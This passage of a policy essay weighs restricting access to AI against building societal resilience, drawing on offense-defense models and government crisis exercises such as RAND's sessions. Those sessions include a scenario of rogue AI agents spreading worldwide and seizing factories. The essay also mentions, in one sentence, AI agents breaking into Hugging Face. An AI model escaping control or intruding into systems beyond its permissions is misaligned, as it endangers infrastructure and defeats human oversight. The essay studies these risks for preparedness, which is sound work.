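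They also expect restrictions to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper, because criminals will ignore licensing rules and a government that begins by monitoring a few huge data centers will end up monitoring many small ones. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit where AI researchers can travel.

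Their most relevant objection to restriction, for a world of cheap AI, is that it can fail suddenly. A country that relies on keeping AI scarce has little protection if someone leaks a model's weights or a breakthrough makes training cheap, two of the ways the Wild Frontier can begin. Restriction may also leave only a few models in use, so that a flaw in one affects every product built on it. Computer worms similarly spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

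Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to limit the damage from a shock and keep functioning. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems, reporting of AI accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whatever happens with AI. They also want governments to encourage open models and competition. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

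Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For years anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Still, for a while during the transition, teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. Writing in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might again favor attackers for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

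Their argument about biology is less convincing. They say AI-assisted bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. But an AI adviser that corrects a user's particular mistakes offers more than written information does. The novice trial, however, gives only weak evidence that this helps beginners.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

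Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that terrorists will try to misuse powerful AI and that society is unprepared, but she doubts that permanently restricting access can work. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first governments could guard the large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

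Chip tracking could run into the same problem. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips to train today, and that number falls by a factor of three each year. Training it would take 41 chips after five years and two after eight. Inspectors can't find two chips in a basement the way they can find a building with 10,000.

Toner recommends making better use of the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. Governments could use this time to help utilities secure their networks, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and plan the recovery from a large cyberattack. How long people remain exposed depends on whether the buffer is long enough:

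period of exposure = time needed to install a defense − adaptation buffer

Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace equipment vulnerable to a dangerous AI capability, and an open model matches that capability six months after it first appears. If the hospitals start work when the capability first appears, they are exposed for a year. The exposure falls to six months if the open model's developer delays release by another six months, or if researchers predict the capability six months before it first appears and the hospitals start work at once.

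Toner supports both measures, so she accepts limited restriction. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want only such a delay. She thinks some of them talk about terrorists because their main fear, that AI itself will take over, sounds too strange. She takes Hendrycks and colleagues at their word that they want to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading.

She does not promise that adaptation will succeed. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and conflict between major powers. These conditions resemble RAND's Wild Frontier, the scenario that most needs a strategy, so hers is least reliable there.

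### How the balance changes as both sides invest

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat the balance between attackers and defenders as dependent on how much each side invests. Both camps sometimes write instead as if a technology simply favored one side. The paper uses contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this pattern could also help explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up what people can already do.

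A small example with software flaws produces the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and the program's owner each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The owner fixes every flaw they find, but installs only a share *s* of the fixes in time. The attacker gets in through any flaw that they have found and the owner has not closed:

chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − p(1 − sp))^10

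| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes installed in time | 90% installed | 50% installed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| 50% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 84.7% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 68.1% | 99.9% |

If the owner installs every fix, better tools on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. If the owner installs only half of the fixes, the defender remains worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is therefore more plausible for a browser that updates itself, and Hendrycks and colleagues' pessimism for a water plant with twenty-year-old software. Under these assumptions, better AI for finding flaws would not protect the plant unless somebody also installed the fixes.

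The two sides may not search independently, though. If they use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the side that runs it first has a large advantage. This is a reason to give defenders early access to new models. The example also leaves out new flaws, which programmers add whenever they change the software.

### Outbreaks are harder to patch

There is less reason to expect defenders to overtake attackers in biology, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models do not cover. A software company can send one fix to every customer, but a vaccine has to reach people one by one while the disease spreads.

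Suppose a new disease has infected 100 people and the total doubles every week. After 20 weeks there are about 105 million cases (100 × 2^20). If a vaccine stops the spread after 10 weeks, the total is about 102,000. AI might cut several weeks from vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

Defenders can also slow the disease. If masks and better ventilation make the total double every two weeks instead of every week, it reaches only 102,000 after 20 weeks, even without a vaccine. Defenders can do much of this preparation before anyone knows what the disease will be. Toner also suggests a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against many viruses.

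DNA companies can try to prevent an outbreak by refusing orders for dangerous sequences. Both camps approve of this, although it restricts access too. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controlling materials and equipment to controlling models, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite DNA screening as an example for AI companies to follow. Screening may also stay effective longer than limits on AI models, because an attacker who has copied a model file still has to obtain the physical material. But it fails if some suppliers don't take part, so it also needs cooperation between countries.

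### A decentralized world with strong defenses

RAND's grid has no scenario in which chips and models spread freely while defense keeps pace. One of the two scenarios in *AI Pathways*, from the American nonprofit Foresight Institute, comes close. In this scenario, shaped by "d/acc" (decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration), people speed up protective technologies in particular. Communities coordinate from the bottom up without central control, use infrastructure that protects their privacy, and build defenses into new systems from the start.

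Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario, which runs to 2035, after interviewing people such as Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The Foresight Institute offers it for criticism, not as a prediction. Readers can check whether the world is moving in this direction by following questions about the scenario's milestones on the forecasting site Metaculus, where they stay open until 2030.

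Defensive technology has to be developed before the offensive technology it counters, but nobody in a decentralized world is responsible for making sure that it is. A company can sell antivirus software, but it earns little from preventing a pandemic among people who aren't its customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rejects defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

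According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, open-weight models encourage innovation and keep power from becoming concentrated, but require strong defenses against misuse. A government that restricted these models would make some attacks harder, but would also leave more power with the few companies and agencies that still had the best AI.

### What each side has to assume

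The two programs depend on different assumptions about cost, speed and the competence of governments.

| | Restricting access | Strengthening defenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cost** | Dangerous AI continues to need enough chips for inspectors to notice | Hospitals, utilities and poorer countries can afford the defenses |
| **Speed of spread** | Controls delay wide access by years | Defenders finish their work before the capability spreads, or soon after |
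| **State competence** | A few powerful governments can track chips, protect secrets and trust each other's inspections | Thousands of agencies, companies and local governments can act on a warning |

Long-term restriction looks difficult because training costs are falling quickly and open models follow closed ones within months. For hacking, it may already be too late, since criminals use capable models that nobody can withdraw. Restriction is more likely to work in biology, where it is less well established that AI gives practical help and a delay could matter more.

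The evidence on government competence is less favorable to resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that resilience requires the U.S. government to pass laws, fund defenses and coordinate many agencies, which it is not known for doing well. They think restriction appeals to politicians partly because a president can order a few AI companies to act without waiting for Congress. But restriction also requires competence, and Chinese companies got around the chip controls for a long time by renting computers abroad.

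Supporters of restriction can reply that resilience works only if a society can recover from the first attack. Societies recovered from computer worms, but a pandemic could kill millions of people before defenses improved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses adopt AI slowly, but this would not slow an attacker, who, as they say themselves, does not have to reorganize a company before causing harm. Delaying access by even a few months could save many lives if it gave a country time to stock up on protective equipment.

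Supporters of resilience can answer that those months are useful only if the country buys the equipment, and that a government that trusts its controls may not hurry to do so. Unlike chip tracking, masks and disease monitoring would also help against a natural pandemic or an attack by someone who had never used AI.

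## Crisis exercises with officials

Restriction and resilience both require governments that can act quickly and competently. Governments have little experience of major AI crises, so researchers run tabletop exercises with people who have worked in government. The participants receive news of a fictional emergency and discuss what to do, usually in the role of ministers or senior officials.

RAND runs a series of crisis exercises with officials under the name "Day After AGI". According to Girven, a member of the RAND team, it had held 52 sessions on nine crises by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Each session lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players per session. The exercises begin with a single emergency and a president who needs advice, unlike Pavel and colleagues' eight scenarios, which describe how a whole world turns out.

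### The "Robot Insurgency"

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which cabinet members and other senior officials agree on recommendations for the president. A facilitator played the national security advisor.

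In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers targeted self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have found that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The committee has to advise the president again. This premise became less far-fetched in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though that incident was far smaller.

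Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. Eleven of the officials formed one group with no analysts, so the other three groups had six officials among 39 people. Smith and colleagues do not compare the groups, but they identify the problems that came up in all four, so at least those problems troubled experienced officials too.

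### Finding out who attacked

The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought the attacker was. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response and measures to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in a broad international coalition. If a rogue AI were responsible, the two countries would have to cooperate almost immediately to lock down their networks. Either kind of cooperation would be hard to secure while the United States was mobilizing against China.

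Suppose the committee sees a 50 percent chance that China is responsible, a 30 percent chance that a rogue AI is, and a 20 percent chance that terrorists are. If it acts on the most likely answer, it has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and the mistake could start a war. Waiting is also hard. Participants said they would favor more aggressive action if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

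They therefore looked for steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

Proliferation would probably make it harder to identify an attacker. There would be more suspects. If criminals are now about as sophisticated as state hackers, as Anthropic concludes, investigators cannot tell from the quality of an attack that a state was behind it. If the attacker used an open-weight model, investigators would also have no developer's records to search.

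### Getting companies to act

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies, some of them abroad, make and operate many of the machines. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing, and on AI companies for people who could analyze it.

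Participants talked more about missing procedures than about missing legal powers. They did not know how to coordinate a selective shutdown with so many companies at short notice. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, though two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. The exercise is therefore consistent with the argument that existing American law would let the government take control of AGI, but officials with that authority may still not know whom to send orders to.

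Officials also struggled to check what companies told them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions about a race between states. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants had to judge whether such claims were true and wanted the government to have its own means of doing so. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This suggests the procedures are too slow for such a crisis, but bypassing them also removes a check on a committee that may have misjudged the situation.

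*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) concludes from interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time. Private firms do most of the frontier research, and much of the harm would occur in places the state does not directly control. RAND has begun to include actors outside government in its exercises. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes exercises in which players acted as business and civil society leaders facing problems caused by AI. These exercises therefore do not test how an overloaded government makes decisions.

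### A cabinet facing an open-weight model

The exercises closest to a proliferation scenario took place in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet, so these sessions are better evidence about officials than most of the Robot Insurgency sessions.

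Criminals are using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, an equally capable competing open-weight model with few safeguards appears. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer can no longer keep the capability away from criminals.

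The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance on what counted as a crisis. In a world of cheap AI, a government could face this problem constantly if it suffered many attacks that were each too small to clearly qualify. The officials also had no overall assessment of their infrastructure's vulnerabilities, so they could not decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's own account of what its model could do. They wanted international cooperation, but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

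Several of the participants' proposals would be useful whether or not a government can restrict access to AI. They asked for agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, reviews of cyberdefenses and independent experts who could test models. They also wanted to give the most exposed organizations specific, practical advice instead of broad public warnings. They suggested using public funding to make developers share information, but this works only if a developer wants the money, and the publisher of a foreign open-weight model may not.

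### Five futures in Ottawa

The Canadian exercise covered a wider range of futures but was less like a crisis. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They discussed in groups what different futures would mean for national security.

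According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organizers built the scenarios by combining five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 combinations and set them all in 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who has the most advanced AI | Rogue actors or wide access |
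| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Many companies in most countries | Both |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but not AGI | Most states and many companies, at different levels | Both |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence that people can control | A few companies or two governments | Neither is central |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence that people can control | One company or government | Neither is central |
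| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody can control | No human | The AI itself is the rogue actor |

In "AI Stall", anyone with a phone and an internet connection can afford capable AI. Criminals and terrorists cause serious harm because defenders are slow to adopt new tools. The government spends more on retraining and income support but can pay for it, because economic growth raises its revenue and AI makes public services cheaper.

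"Precarious Precipice" is closer to the Wild Frontier. Advanced models keep getting cheaper to build and spread so widely that even large companies have their own. Malicious groups and rogue states can use AI to develop weapons. Many people lose their jobs, and unreliable systems cause accidents in critical infrastructure. Governments risk falling behind their rivals if they adopt AI too slowly and creating new weaknesses if they adopt it too quickly.

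None of the five scenarios includes the premise of RAND's Wild Frontier, that many actors have AGI. The organizers left AGI out because they expected it to lead almost immediately to superintelligence, which they gave to only a few developers. If several years passed after AGI without anything much more powerful, their scenarios would not cover the world RAND describes.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main recommendation is that governments start preparing now, including for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5 percent chance would justify having plans. Against rogue actors, they want governments to limit the spread of AI that could significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Where necessary, governments should also strengthen cyberdefenses, restrict access to tools for making biological material and get better at detecting new diseases. Other recommendations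 include:

- limits on AI in areas such as nuclear launch decisions
- arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers
- checks to stop one company or faction from controlling the most powerful AI
- a ban on AGI and superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable

They divide such measures into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They suggest implementing both as soon as possible because the stakes are so high, though a government would normally start with the first kind. They call the cost relatively modest but don't estimate it. A long list without priorities is of limited help to a government already short of staff and attention. Some of the measures also work against each other, since they recommend both wide access to computing power and limits on the spread of dangerous models.

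### What an exercise can establish

RAND describes the aim of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they are good at revealing gaps in planning. If players want to shut down a power network and nobody knows whom to call, a real committee might have the same problem, even if the scenario is unlikely. An official can then check whether a plan exists. There may be one, because real officials have lawyers, staff and classified plans that players in a two-hour game do not.

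The players' requests depend on the scenario. They ask for cyberdefenses when it involves a cyberattack and for disease monitoring when it involves a pandemic. Their requests also don't prove that these capabilities would have worked. Smith and colleagues propose running the Robot Insurgency again with participants who already have some of the capabilities that earlier groups wanted, such as rapid attribution of the attack. Comparing the results with those of the earlier runs would give much better evidence of whether the capabilities help than the requests alone.

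The exercises also give no evidence of how likely their scenarios are, because the players have to accept the premise. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) presented senior international leaders with a scenario about the misuse of AI in biology. NTI held the exercise partly because it expects such harm to become easier for malicious actors to cause, but the discussion could not test that expectation.

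The attacker in a scripted exercise is also less resourceful than a real one, who would react to what the government did. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise with members of two US House committees, an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. The only opponent in this exercise was a state, but organizers could use the same method to simulate a dozen criminal groups at once.

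### Several crises at once

None of these exercises tested the overload from simultaneous crises that proliferation scenarios describe. Girven says the crises RAND has used include economic disruption, cyberattacks, rogue agents and international confrontations, but each session deals with one scenario.

RAND's exercise on biological threats comes closest to testing how people would handle simultaneous crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic, while several states and nonstate groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants had to consider the pandemic and the threat of attacks together, and they disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups most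 likely to misuse them. But both problems were biological, and the participants' highest priority for both was better disease monitoring.

Participants elsewhere also worried about combined shocks. In the Robot Insurgency, they feared that China or another state would take advantage of the attack, and asked for ways to deter this. The Ottawa group discussing "Precarious Precipice" thought that AI-assisted crime and terrorism would do more damage in a society already suffering from mass unemployment and distrust. These concerns are plausible, but no group had to manage combined shocks.

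A government can handle a single crisis well and still fail when several happen at once. Suppose it has 20 specialists who can analyze an AI-enabled attack, and each attack occupies eight of them for a week. In an exercise with one attack, it would have more than enough specialists. If five attacks happened in the same week, the specialists could work on only two at a time. They would not start on the fifth until the third week, by which time there might be new attacks.

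Organizers could test this by running several committees at once, each with its own crisis, and making them share a limited supply of specialists, money and the president's time. Organizers could then see which problems the committees postponed and how much worse those problems became.
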